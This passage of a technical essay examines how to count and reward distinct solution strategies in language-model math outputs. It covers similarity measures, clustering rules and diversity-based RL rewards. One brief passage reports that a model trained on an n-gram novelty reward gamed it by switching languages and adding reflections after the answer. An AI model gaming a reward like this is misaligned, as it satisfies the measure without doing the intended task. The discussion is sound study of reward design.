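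D also changes little when a researcher divides one strategy into two very similar ones. Leinster and Cobbold give the example of three unrelated species that make up 10%, 30% and 60% of a community, for which D is 2.17. Suppose biologists split the largest species into two equal halves. D rises to 3.57 if they treat the halves as unrelated, but only to 2.26 if they give them a similarity of 0.9. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) notes that a division into types may be somewhat artificial, and that similarity scores reduce the harm this does.

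The self-pairs make D depend on the number of solutions. In the running example, the mean score between different solutions is 0.41, and its reciprocal is 2.44. If that mean stayed the same, D would be about 2.24 for sixteen solutions and 2.39 for sixty-four. Comparisons between models should therefore use equal numbers of correct solutions. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares two training methods on the 441 problems of the MATH500 benchmark for which both gave at least eight correct solutions out of 32. For each problem, it draws eight correct solutions per method and averages over 10,000 draws. The paper clusters the solutions by average linkage with a fixed threshold, but drawing equal numbers of solutions would also work for D.

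D gives rare strategies little weight. If fifteen of sixteen solutions share one strategy and the last uses another, D is only 1.13. In Leinster and Cobbold's family of measures, a parameter q controls this weight, and D is the measure at q = 2. At q = 0, the measure is a sum in which each solution contributes one divided by the total of its scores with all solutions, itself included. For transitive yes-or-no judgments, this sum equals the number of clusters, which is 2 for the sixteen solutions above. For the running example, the measure falls from 1.96 at q = 0 to 1.61 as q grows without limit. Leinster and Cobbold recommend plotting the measure against q, since which of two communities is more diverse can depend on q.

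### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, define another effective number. Write the scores as a matrix K with ones on the diagonal, and let λ₁, …, λₙ be the eigenvalues of K/n. The Vendi score is

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), with 0 ln 0 = 0.

When the judgments are transitive, the nonzero eigenvalues of K/n are the shares of solutions in each cluster, and the Vendi score is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of those shares. With graded scores, the Vendi score uses the eigenvalues in place of the shares.

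The Vendi score and D can differ considerably. For two solutions with a score of 0.5, the eigenvalues of K/2 are 0.75 and 0.25, so the Vendi score is 1.75, while D is 1.33. One reason is that the sum of λᵢ² equals the mean of the squared scores, and squaring 0.5 gives only 0.25. Middling scores therefore reduce the Vendi score less than they reduce D.

### Why non-transitive judgments need repair

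The Vendi score requires K to be positive semidefinite, which means that the sum Σᵢ Σⱼ bᵢ bⱼ K(i, j) is at least zero for any numbers b₁, …, bₙ. Equivalently, K has no negative eigenvalues, whose logarithms would be undefined.

A symmetric matrix of yes-or-no judgments with ones on the diagonal meets this requirement exactly when the judgments are transitive.

1. Suppose the judgments are transitive. They then define clusters, and K(i, j) is 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters. The double sum splits into one part per cluster, and each part is the square of the sum of that cluster's b values. Squares are never negative, so K is positive semidefinite.
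2. Suppose the judgments are not transitive. Then there are solutions A, B and C with A ~ B and B ~ C but not A ~ C. Choose b = 1 for A, −1 for B, 1 for C and 0 for all others. The self-pairs add 3, and the two matching pairs add −2 each. The sum is −1, so K is not positive semidefinite.

The 3 × 3 matrix for such a chain also has determinant −1, and a positive semidefinite matrix cannot have a negative determinant. Letchford and Sørensen (2010), in *Binary positive semidefinite matrices and associated integer polytopes*, prove a more general version that allows zeros on the diagonal. They also show that finding the best matrix of this kind for given pair weights is at least as hard as the clique partitioning problem, also called correlation clustering. Repairing the judgments while keeping them yes-or-no therefore means clustering the solutions.

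Graded scores can also fail this requirement. In the running example, any four of the five solutions meet it, but all five together do not. The eigenvalues of K are about 2.74, 1.50, 0.66, 0.11 and −0.01. Setting the negative eigenvalue to zero and rescaling the rest gives a Vendi score of 2.84. Alternatively, lowering every pair score by just over 1.3% removes the negative eigenvalue and gives a Vendi score of 2.86. The matrix of yes-or-no answers at a threshold of 0.5 has a smallest eigenvalue of −0.73, so it needs a much larger correction.

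If a judge sorts the whole set repeatedly, the averaged scores need no correction to make their matrix positive semidefinite. Each run gives a partition, whose matrix is positive semidefinite, and averaging such matrices preserves that property.

### Kernel versions of semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, the measure from *Semantic Uncertainty*, does not account for how similar its groups of answers are to one another. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) replace the groups with a kernel, a positive semidefinite matrix of similarities whose diagonal entries sum to 1. Their measure is the entropy of the kernel's eigenvalues, which equals the logarithm of the Vendi score when the kernel is K/n. They prove that semantic entropy is a special case, since for any clustering some kernel gives exactly the same value.

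They also offer a way to build a valid kernel from inconsistent judgments:

1. A classifier compares each pair of answers in both directions. Each direction adds 1 to the weight of the line between them if one answer entails the other, 0.5 if the relation is neutral and 0 if they contradict each other.
2. From these weights comes the graph Laplacian L. Its diagonal holds the total weight of the lines at each answer, and its other entries are the line weights with a minus sign.
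3. The heat kernel is e^(−tL). It describes how heat placed on one answer would spread along the lines in time t. Rescaling makes every diagonal entry equal to 1/n.

The heat kernel is positive semidefinite for any symmetric judgments, transitive or not. In a chain A–B–C whose two links each have weight 1, the kernel at t = 1 gives the matched pairs a similarity of 0.72 and the unmatched pair, A and C, 0.30. Their shared match with B makes A and C somewhat similar but no longer forces them together.

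However, the choice of t affects the result much as the choice of threshold does in clustering. The effective number for this chain is 2.60 at t = 0.5, 2.01 at t = 1 and 1.44 at t = 2. Nikitin and colleagues choose t using validation data, or from plots that show which values make the entropy collapse towards zero.

They tested the method on 60 combinations of models and question sets, and it usually predicted wrong answers better than semantic entropy. On SVAMP, a set of simple math word problems, a wrong answer from Llama 2 70B Chat had higher uncertainty than a right one 76% of the time with the heat kernel and 62% with semantic entropy. Some of the gain may come from the half credit for neutral pairs, which semantic entropy does not give. The tests concern final answers, so they don't show how well the kernel would measure variety of strategy.

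### Several tags for one solution

Letting a solution have more than one strategy also avoids a partition. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, did this for 4,895 competition problems, each with a human solution and a model solution. A language model listed the three to five most important reusable strategies in each solution, and fixed rules matched them to 30 templates, such as case analysis or coordinate setup. The templates serve as unordered tags, and a solution can have several.

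The earlier solution that combines the ideas of S2 and S4 would have both of their tags, so nobody has to decide whether it belongs with S2 or S4. Sharing a tag is still not transitive, but this causes no conflict because the method never sorts solutions into groups.

Tags can also supply valid scores. One such score is the number of tags two solutions share, divided by the square root of the product of their tag counts. The combined solution then scores 0.71 with both S2 and S4, which score 0 with each other. These scores always form a positive semidefinite matrix, and the resulting Vendi score never exceeds the number of distinct tags. In this example, which has two distinct tags, the Vendi score is about 1.9.

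Liang and colleagues used their tags to compare human and model solutions, and their scheme would need changes to score variety. Their strategies are closer to techniques than to main ideas. A solution with a single idea still gets about three tags, some of which must describe minor steps. The list also has no template for derivatives, so S4 would probably fall under general algebra, close to S2.

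### Objections to effective numbers

An effective number is harder to interpret than a count. Five solutions split into a group of three and a group of two, with nothing in common between the groups, have a D of 1.92. The running example, where the solutions form a chain, has a D of 1.89. Leinster and Cobbold reply that effective numbers at least allow meaningful ratios. If two equally large sets with nothing in common each have a D of 3, their union has a D of 6. This makes effective numbers well suited to comparing models, but a reader can't tell from a D of 1.89 how the solutions relate to one another.

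The effective number also doesn't show which strategies were used. *Beyond Accuracy* found that models fell furthest short of human solvers in geometry and number theory. An effective number might reveal low variety in those topics, but a researcher would still need a list of strategies to find out which human ones the models had missed. The scores can still help a researcher choose which solutions to read. S1 has the lowest mean score with the whole set, at 0.38, so it is the most unusual solution. S3, in the middle of the chain, has the highest, at 0.62.

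Calibration is a more serious problem, because D depends on the size of the scores and not only on their order. Squaring every score in the running example leaves the order unchanged but raises D from 1.89 to 2.45, and taking square roots lowers it to 1.52. Leinster and Cobbold accept this dependence, arguing that diversity is subjective and means little until someone specifies which characteristics matter. That defence works less well for repeated judge calls, since a score of 0.4 may mean that two solutions are partly alike or that the judge is unsure. If a true partition exists, the scores can be calibrated against labelled pairs, as for thresholds. Each score is then the probability that two solutions share a strategy, and D is the reciprocal of the mean probability.

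Small differences in wording can also add up, especially in the Vendi score. Suppose all solutions use one strategy, but differences in phrasing lower every pair score to 0.9. The Vendi score is then 1.76 for sixteen solutions and 2.07 for sixty-four, and it keeps growing with sample size, while D stays near 1.1. Friedman and Dieng warn that an oversensitive similarity function makes every set look diverse, and that even random noise can score highly.

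*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) includes the Vendi score in its benchmark of embedding-based measures. The usual cosine scores between embeddings always form a positive semidefinite matrix, so they need no repair, but they change a lot when a math solution is reworded. Scores from a strategy judge should change less, though they may need repair.

A researcher can test any combination of scores and formula before relying on it. Lee and colleagues wrote one prompt that asks for three solutions using different methods and another that asks for three presentations of the same method. A suitable measure should be close to 1 for the second kind of set and clearly higher for the first.

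## How the clustering rule changes the number of strategies reported

Effective numbers don't require choosing a clustering rule, but most papers report a count, which depends on the rule. The table shows the results for the running example at a threshold of 0.5. The last column shows how many of the judge's ten yes-or-no answers each result contradicts.

| Method | Result | Answers contradicted |
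|---|---|---|
| Transitive closure (single linkage) | 1 | 6 |
| Average linkage | 3 | 2 |
| Complete linkage | 3 | 2 |
| Correlation clustering, all answers weighted equally | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| Correlation clustering, weights of score − 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Greedy clustering | 2 or 3, depending on the order | 2 or 3 |
| Effective number D | 1.89 | none, since it uses the scores directly |

The judge's answers are the same in every row, but the number of strategies ranges from 1 to 3. A reader who learns only that a model "used three strategies" cannot tell whether another standard rule would have produced a count of one.

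### Bounds that follow from the judgments

The judgments themselves limit how far some of these counts can vary. At a fixed threshold, every pair counts as either "same" or "different". Consider four numbers:

- c is the number of connected groups, which is the count from transitive closure.
- g is the count from greedy clustering, in any order.
- α is the size of the largest set of solutions that the judge calls different from one another.
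- θ is the smallest number of groups in a partition that puts no "different" pair together.

They always satisfy c ≤ g ≤ α ≤ θ.

The first two inequalities hold because, in every order, each greedy cluster lies inside one connected group and the judge calls the clusters' first members different from one another. If no group in a partition contains a "different" pair, each solution in a largest set of mutually "different" solutions must be in a separate group, so the last inequality, α ≤ θ, also holds.

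In the running example, c is 1, g is 2 or 3, and both α and θ are 3. α is 3 because the largest set of mutually "different" solutions is S1, S3 and S5. α and θ can differ. Suppose five solutions match in a ring: A with B, B with C, C with D, D with E, and E with A. Any three include a matching pair, so α is 2. But no three all match, so a group without a "different" pair holds at most two solutions. The five solutions therefore need three groups, and θ is 3.

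The two ends, c and θ, are equal exactly when the judgments are transitive. If the judgments are transitive, no connected group contains a "different" pair, so the connected groups form a partition of the kind θ counts, and θ is at most c. Conversely, suppose c = θ, and take a partition into θ groups with no "different" pair inside any group. Each of these groups lies inside one connected group, and every connected group contains at least one of them. Since c = θ, each connected group is exactly one group of the partition. It therefore contains no "different" pair, so the judgments are transitive.

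The gap between c and θ therefore measures how much the number of strategies reported can vary with the clustering rule. In the running example, the gap is 2 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0 at any threshold above 0.7. The judge can still be wrong when the gap is 0.

Some rules can give a count above θ. Without S5, the running example has a θ of 2, from the groups {S1, S2} and {S3, S4}. Complete linkage merges S2 with S3 first because they have the highest score, which leaves S1 and S4 alone and gives a count of 3. Correlation clustering can't give a count below c, because splitting a cluster whose two parts have no "same" answer between them would remove contradictions without adding any.

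Union-find gives c almost immediately. Computing α and θ is NP-hard in general, but software can usually find their exact values for a set of a few dozen solutions.

### When a fixed rule reverses a ranking

Comparisons between models can be unreliable even when they use the same rule for every model. Suppose model X produces the five-solution chain, while model Y produces five solutions that fall into two clean groups, one of three and one of two.

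| Method | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive closure | 1 | 2 |
| Greedy clustering, averaged over orders | 2.47 | 2 |
| Complete linkage | 3 | 2 |
| Effective number D | 1.89 | 1.92 |

Y has more strategies than X under transitive closure, but X has more under complete linkage, where the effective numbers are almost equal. Only X's count changes, because Y's judgments are transitive. In general, the choice of rule matters most for models whose solutions cause the most conflicts, and models can differ in how many they cause. For instance, a model that often confirms its answer by a second method will write more solutions that combine two ideas, and so produce more bridges.

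Averaging over many problems doesn't solve this. Suppose X produces the chain on one problem in ten, and on all other problems both models produce two clean groups. Transitive closure then gives an average of 1.9 strategies for X and 2 for Y, while complete linkage gives 2.1 for X and 2 for Y. Adding more problems of the same kind makes each difference look more certain, even though the two rules rank the models in opposite orders.

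The bounds c and θ can show whether a ranking depends on the clustering rule. X's count ranges from 1 (c) to 3 (θ), which includes Y's count of 2, so their ranking depends on the rule. If X's average c were higher than Y's average θ, transitive closure and greedy clustering in any order would both rank X higher. Complete linkage needs a separate check because its count can exceed θ.

On the 80 problems in *Beyond Accuracy*, DeepSeek used 152 distinct strategies and GPT used 151, so changing two grouping decisions could reverse their order. The order does reverse if only strategies from the human reference list count, with 130 for GPT and 128 for DeepSeek. Gemini used 184 strategies in total and Claude used 110, so altering their ranks would take dozens of changed decisions, nearly all in the same direction.

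### The expected number of strategies in a fixed draw

Lee and colleagues sample 64 solutions per problem, keep the correct ones and sort them into clusters. A raw count of clusters tends to grow with the number of solutions, which favours models that produce more correct ones. Lee and colleagues therefore estimate how many clusters a fixed number of solutions would contain.

Let M be the number of correct solutions and N the size of the draw, here 16. The expected number of clusters follows from the same formula as for the 32 responses earlier, applied only to correct solutions:

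cov = Σ [1 − C(M − n, N) / C(M, N)],

where the sum runs over all clusters and n is the size of each. If all 64 solutions are correct, a cluster of sixteen adds more than 0.99, a cluster of four adds 0.69, a pair adds 0.44, and a singleton (a cluster with one member) adds 16/64 = 0.25.

False singletons can therefore raise the result considerably. If the judge wrongly splits one solution from a large cluster, the new singleton adds 0.25 and the large cluster's contribution hardly changes, so two false singletons per problem add about 0.5. With GPT-5.2 as judge, the gap between the base version of Qwen2.5-3B and the version trained with GRPO is 2.302 − 1.786 = 0.516. If the base model had two more false singletons per problem than the trained one, they would account for almost all of this gap.

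If some solutions are incorrect, M is smaller and each singleton adds more (N/M). If the judge wrongly isolates a share e of a model's correct solutions, the eM false singletons together add eM × N/M = eN, whatever M is. An excess of 0.516 then requires e to be about 3.2 percentage points higher for the base model. That is a small difference in error rates, and it is plausible that an untrained model's less orderly solutions are harder to group.

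Other evidence from Lee and colleagues makes it unlikely that false singletons explain the whole decline. Their prompt favours merging, and the gap is still 0.34 under their second judge. The number of strategies also kept falling with longer training, from 1.786 after 100 steps of GRPO to 1.450 after 200. Disorderly base-model solutions would not explain a decline between two trained versions. For the larger Qwen2.5-7B, however, the gap between the base model and GRPO is only 0.195, less than one false singleton per problem would add.

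Such errors affect some measures more than others. Suppose 64 solutions truly form two groups of 32, and the judge wrongly isolates one solution from each group.

| Measure | True value | With two false singletons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | 2 | 4 |
| Expected clusters in a draw of 16 | 2 | 2.50 |
| Exponential of the Shannon entropy | 2 | 2.30 |
| Effective number D, from the clusters | 2 | 2.13 |

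False merges lower the expected number of strategies. Merging two large clusters lowers it by about 1, which is as much as four false singletons raise it. Merging two singletons lowers it by only 0.06, because the draw would probably have missed at least one of them anyway.

Lee and colleagues describe their estimator as unbiased. This is correct if the judge would group any 16 solutions the same way on their own as within the full set, but non-transitive judgments don't guarantee that. In the running example, 4 of the 10 possible pairs of solutions match, so drawing two solutions at a time and clustering each draw separately gives an average of 1.6 strategies under any of the linkage rules. Clustering all five solutions first and then applying the formula gives 1 with transitive closure and 1.8 with complete linkage.

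Singletons also affect methods that adjust for strategies missing from the sample. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measure the variety of factual claims in language models' answers. They first estimate a sample's coverage, meaning the share of the model's output that belongs to claims already seen. With n claims, f₁ singletons and f₂ clusters of two, the estimate is

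1 − (f₁/n) · (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂).

In the example with 64 solutions, the two false singletons lower the estimated coverage from 100% to about 97%. Wright and colleagues then shrink every model's sample until its coverage matches the lowest among the models. False singletons in one model's answers can therefore shrink the samples of all the other models and lower their measured variety.

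### Accuracy on pairs and accuracy of the count

A judge can be accurate on pairs and still miscount strategies. At the 85% agreement with human labels that Lee and colleagues report, 18 of the 120 pairs among sixteen solutions would be wrong on average. If those errors are scattered, correlation clustering may still recover the true groups. But one false "same" can lower the strategy count even when the other 119 pairs are right. It merges two groups under single linkage, and it merges two strategies with one solution each under any rule.

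It is more informative to compare whole partitions. Three measures are common.

**Pairwise F1** compares the pairs of solutions that a clustering puts together with the pairs that truly share a strategy. Precision is the share of the clustering's pairs that truly match, and recall is the share of truly matching pairs that the clustering puts together. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It gives no credit for correctly separated pairs, so a clustering can't score well just because most pairs are "different".

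**The adjusted Rand index** corrects for chance. Let A and B be the numbers of pairs that each of two partitions puts together, S the number that both put together, and T the number of all pairs. Random partitions with the same group sizes would share E = AB/T pairs on average. The index is

(S − E) / ((A + B)/2 − E).

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for random ones. It can be as low as −0.5, according to *KCluster* (2025), which uses it to compare automatic groupings of exercises with experts' groupings.

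**Variation of information** is a distance, so 0 means the partitions are identical. It is the sum of two conditional entropies. The first is the uncertainty about a solution's cluster given its true group, which grows when the clustering splits true groups. The second is the uncertainty about a solution's true group given its cluster, which grows when the clustering merges true groups. Reporting the two separately shows which kind of error dominates.

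The next table applies these measures to sixteen solutions that truly form two groups of eight.

| Clustering | Count | Pair accuracy | Pairwise F1 | Adjusted Rand index | Variation of information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution split off from each group | 4 | 88% | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| One group cut in half | 3 | 87% | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| One solution from each group swapped | 2 | 77% | 0.75 | 0.53 | 1.09 |
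| Both groups merged | 1 | 47% | 0.64 | 0 | 1.00 |

Only the clustering with the swap has the correct number of strategies, but it scores worse on every measure than both clusterings with too many. This is reasonable because the swap puts more pairs wrong. Researchers should therefore report the error in the count alongside any measure of agreement. Cutting a group in half scores better than splitting off two solutions on variation of information, but worse on F1 and the adjusted Rand index.

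The adjusted Rand index has a further weakness for math, where all solutions to a problem may share one strategy. When they do, any clustering that splits them scores 0, whether it isolates one solution out of sixteen or separates all of them. For short answers, *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* reports its agreement measures separately for questions where people found one meaning and questions where they found several. It would also help to report strategy agreement separately for problems with one strategy and problems with several.

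The same measures can also show how stable a clustering is across repeated runs. *AgentGrad* (2026) had a language model group the same written feedback on prompts five times. The adjusted Rand index between runs was 0.52 on one dataset and 0.41 on another. High agreement would not show that the groups are right, because a judge that put everything in one group every time would also agree with itself perfectly.

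Grouping errors matter most when each model has few solutions. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) have a language model judge summarise the techniques in each math proof and then sort the summaries of all models' proofs into groups. For each problem, they use these groups to compute the entropy of each model's techniques from at most four correct proofs, and then compare the entropies of two models. If both models use one technique for all four proofs, both have an entropy of 0 and they tie. If the judge wrongly puts one of a model's four proofs in a separate group, that model's entropy rises to 0.56 and it wins the comparison.

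### Comparisons of clustering rules on real outputs

No published study appears to have run several clustering rules on the same strategy judgments of math solutions. The closest studies use other kinds of text, and many change the similarity measure along with the clustering rule.

Wright and colleagues used a form of greedy clustering in which a claim joins an earlier one if each entails the other. They compared it with running DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions, on embeddings of the same claims. With a distance threshold of 0.2 and a minimum cluster size of two, DBSCAN produced a similar number of clusters. A language model then rated samples from both clusterings.

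| | Greedy clustering by entailment | DBSCAN on embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Checked singletons that belonged in a cluster | 13.8% | 0.4% |
| Cohesion of clusters, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 4.17 | 3.48 |

The clusters were therefore quite different even when the counts were similar. This is expected because, with a minimum size of two, DBSCAN normally gives the same groups as single linkage, which leaves few solutions ungrouped but forms loose chains.

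However, the lower cohesion may come from the embeddings as much as from the clustering rule. Wright and colleagues note that the embeddings of "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" have a similarity of 0.94. If distance is one minus similarity, DBSCAN would join these two opposite claims even without a chain.

The same problem appears in an example from *SINdex* (2025), a paper on detecting false answers. For one set of responses, agglomerative clustering of embeddings (repeated merging, as in the linkage rules) produced three groups, while two-way entailment produced five. The entailment method separated "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" from "The answer is Saturn" because only the longer answer entails the other.

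*GUT-IS* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it applied three algorithms to the same similarities. It clustered concepts from information systems research and compared the results with a human grouping. Agglomerative clustering matched the human grouping best. The Leiden method, which looks for densely connected groups in a graph, came close at its best setting, but its agreement varied more across settings. Spectral clustering, which uses eigenvectors of the similarity matrix, did worse at almost all settings.

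Comparing items one by one also seems to reduce accuracy. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators* (2026), which tests language models on database tasks, found that a model grouped data much more accurately when it saw all items at once. The paper attributes the difference to early mistakes that cause later ones and to a grouping standard that shifts as the model works through the items.

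The clustering rule hardly matters when groups are well separated. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) grouped benchmarks by the scores of 52 small language models. The results were not fundamentally different under single, complete or average linkage, or under Ward's method, another clustering rule.

Rankings can also stay the same when the rule for matching answers changes. *Anchor and Check* replaced exact text matching with an entailment classifier on two question sets. Every method that relied on agreement between answers scored 1.1 to 2.6 points lower, but no overall comparison between methods changed by more than 0.4 points. The change affected all the methods to a similar degree, whereas changing the clustering rule affects models X and Y unequally.

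The direction of the errors matters for such comparisons. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that false splits make a model look less consistent than it is, and false merges make it look more consistent. They cite an accuracy of about 94% for grouping short factual answers, and say most of the errors were false splits of wordy refusals. If wordy math solutions are also falsely split, models that write longer solutions would get higher strategy counts.

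### What to report with a strategy count

With the following details, readers could reproduce a strategy count or recompute it under another rule:

- The judge's exact version and prompt, the number of calls per pair, the order of the two solutions, and the resulting scores. Sixteen solutions have only 120 pair scores, so a study of 500 problems could publish all of them in a file of 60,000 numbers.
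- The clustering rule and threshold, and any detail that can change the result. For average linkage this includes the version of the mean, for greedy clustering the order of the solutions, and for a judge that sorts batches the batch size and the choice of representatives.
- The share of non-transitive triples and the average values of c and θ. Researchers who assume transitivity can test it this way. Min and colleagues, for example, already store their judgments for reuse, so they would only need to add the pairs that their procedure skipped.
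- The number of correct solutions for each model and problem, the size of the draw if the count is an expected value, and the cluster sizes. The sizes show how much of a difference between models comes from singletons.
- The error in the count on complete sets of solutions that people have sorted, with splits and merges listed separately, and the variation between repeated runs of the judge.
- The main comparison between models under both transitive closure and complete linkage. If the ranking changes, the paper should say that the judgments don't settle which model uses more strategies.

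## Training rewards computed from cluster sizes

If a study publishes its pair scores, readers can recompute its strategy counts under another clustering rule. But when the clusters determine a training reward, recomputing them afterward doesn't change what the model has already learned from the original rule.

### From a partition to an advantage

In GRPO, the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, often eight, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Training then uses the advantage, which compares a solution with the rest of its group:

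z = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes a solution more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If five of eight solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct solution gets an advantage of 0.77 and each wrong one gets −1.29.

Uniqueness-Aware RL, the method in *Rewarding the Rare*, multiplies each solution's advantage by 1/f^α, where f is the size of the solution's cluster and α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0, this is plain GRPO. At α = 1, the weights in each cluster add up to 1, so the weights in a group add up to the number of strategies.

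The weights have no effect on a group in which every solution is correct because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, they multiply advantages that are all zero. Easy problems therefore contribute nothing, however varied their solutions are.

The weights also apply to wrong solutions, since the judge sorts the whole group. With α = 1 and the numbers above, a wrong solution in a cluster of five has an advantage of −0.26, while a wrong solution with a strategy of its own keeps the full −1.29. Failed attempts at rare strategies are therefore penalised more than failures at common ones. This could discourage strategies that the model can't yet carry out, though the paper doesn't examine this possibility.

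### Results of Uniqueness-Aware RL

The judge is a larger model from the same family as the model in training, for example Qwen2.5-72B for Qwen2.5-7B. It receives all eight solutions in one prompt and returns a partition, so no clustering rule is involved. The main text describes a single query, but the appendix lists three prompts. The first asks for the judgment, and the other two convert the judge's prose answer into a list of labels. The first prompt favours merging because it allows separate groups only when the overarching strategies are "completely distinct".

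For math, the researchers trained on 8,523 problems and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The table shows pass@k for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over k from 1 to K. HLE is the math part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark.

| | AIME, K = 64 | AIME, K = 256 | HLE, K = 64 | HLE, K = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.131 | 0.302 | 0.112 | 0.291 |
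| Plain GRPO | 0.116 | 0.273 | 0.112 | 0.273 |
| Uniqueness-Aware RL | 0.160 | 0.335 | 0.138 | 0.291 |

The method beats plain GRPO in every column, but on HLE at K = 256 it only ties with the untrained model. With Qwen3-8B on HLE at K = 64, it scored 0.217, against 0.190 for plain GRPO and 0.205 and 0.201 for Forking Token and DAPO, two other methods that try to preserve exploration. The differences are small, and the tables have no error bars.

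Pass@k can rise without any new strategies, so a smaller study in the same paper is more relevant. For 20 AIME problems, the researchers collected human solutions, merged those with the same core plan, and checked by hand which plans appeared among 32 attempts. The trained model covered more plans than the original on 4 problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, coverage rose from two of five plans to all five. If neither model were better, there would be a one in sixteen chance of all four differences favouring the trained model. The comparison also leaves out the model trained with plain GRPO, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the cluster weights.

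The paper acknowledges that misclustering may distort the reward, but it doesn't appear to test whether the judge would return the same partition twice. Its list of hyperparameters also omits the value of α, so it's hard to say how much a clustering error would matter.

### The running example as a training group

Suppose S1 to S5 belong to a group of eight, the other three solutions are wrong, and each wrong one forms its own cluster. With α = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the advantages are as follows:

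| | Plain GRPO | Transitive closure | Complete linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| S2, S3, S4 and S5, each | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Each wrong solution | −1.29 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Sum over the group | 0 | −3.10 | −1.55 |

Transitive closure gives each correct solution a weight of 1/5. Complete linkage gives S1 a weight of 1 and each of the other four a weight of 1/2. S1's weight is five times as large under complete linkage, although the solutions and the judge's answers are the same.

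Transitive closure also removes the distinction the method is supposed to make, since S1 gets no more credit than S4. Training then pushes the model less strongly towards all five correct solutions, but still pushes it away from the wrong ones at full strength.

With greedy clustering, the weight on S1 depends on the order of the solutions. It can be 1/3, 1/2 or 1, and it averages 0.59 over random orders. Over many training steps, this variation would mostly act as noise.

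A smaller α reduces the effect of the clustering rule. At α = 0.5, the weight on S1 is 0.45 under transitive closure and 1 under complete linkage, a factor of 2.2 instead of 5. But a smaller α also reduces the reward for strategies that really are rare.

### What each rule can reward by mistake

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model under different clustering rules, so what follows is reasoning from the formulas.

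Clustering rules that split easily can reward trivial variation. Suppose six correct solutions complete the square, and one of them uses unusual notation. If the judge wrongly calls that solution different from just one of the others, complete linkage cannot keep all six together. If the merging order leaves the unusual solution on its own, its weight rises from 1/6 to 1. Single linkage would keep all six together, so its weight would stay at 1/6.

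Whether this does lasting harm probably depends on the kind of error. Random false splits favour a different solution each time, so they mostly cancel out over training. But if the judge regularly treats an extra check at the end as a new method, solutions with such a check earn more credit, and the model can learn to add them.

Rules that chain have the opposite problem, because they can give a new strategy too little credit. Suppose five solutions complete the square, one uses the derivative, one combines both ideas, and one is wrong. Transitive closure puts the seven correct solutions in one cluster, so the derivative solution gets a weight of 1/7. Correlation clustering places the combined solution with the five and gives the derivative solution a weight of 1. Transitive closure would also have given it a weight of 1 if the model had not written the combined solution, so its credit depends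 on which other solutions the model writes in the same round.

I expect the splitting errors to be the more dangerous of the two, because a model can easily find superficial variations and repeat them on every problem, while lost credit for a new strategy only leaves the model closer to what plain GRPO would have produced.

### A reward from pairwise answers

DARLING, the training method of Li and colleagues, starts from pairwise judgments. For each response, it computes the share of the other responses that differ from it, scales this share to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the quality reward by the result. In the paper's example, two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so it scores 2/3, while the remaining two jokes score 1.

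The pairwise answers are enough to compute this share, so the method doesn't need a partition. But Li and colleagues also cluster equivalent responses first, without saying how they settle conflicting answers. With transitive judgments, both procedures give the same result. For the five correct solutions of the running example on their own, they don't:

| Source of the share | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
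|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise answers | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Transitive closure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete linkage | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The zeros matter because DARLING multiplies. Unless the scaling step raises them, five correct solutions would earn the same reward as five wrong ones.

Bridges also reduce credit less in the version based on pairwise answers. In the group of eight with one combined solution, the derivative solution differs from six of the other seven and scores 0.86. It would score 1 if the combined solution had only completed the square. The bridge therefore reduces the derivative solution's credit by 14%, compared with 86% under transitive closure with weights of 1/f.

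For math, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on pairs labelled by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The classifier matched 89% of the labels on 200 held-out examples, which measures agreement with another model rather than with people. The labelling prompt counts two solutions as different if they share a general approach but differ in crucial intermediate steps. This standard is much finer than the one in *Rewarding the Rare*, so the two methods would reward different things even if their judges made no mistakes.

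DARLING improved accuracy over plain GRPO on four competition benchmarks. For a 4-billion-parameter model, average pass@1 rose from 23.4% to 26.9% and pass@128 from 53.4% to 61.0%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.9 and 10.2 percentage points. Li and colleagues measure variety in math by pass@128 and don't count strategies, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from new strategies.

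They also tried a cruder reward, the share of a response's four-word sequences that appear in no other response. The model learned to increase this reward by switching languages or by adding reflections after the final answer on how hard the problem had been. Its pass@1 fell slightly below that of plain GRPO. The next experiment suggests that models can also exploit a strategy judge, though this should be harder than exploiting a word count.

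### Training against a strategy judge

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with a bonus for rare strategies. An open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, sorted the correct solutions in each group of eight, using the instructions they had written for GPT-5.2. A solution in a cluster of size n then received one of three bonuses on top of its reward for correctness:

- 1/√n, for which the total over a group is highest when the solutions are spread evenly over the strategies
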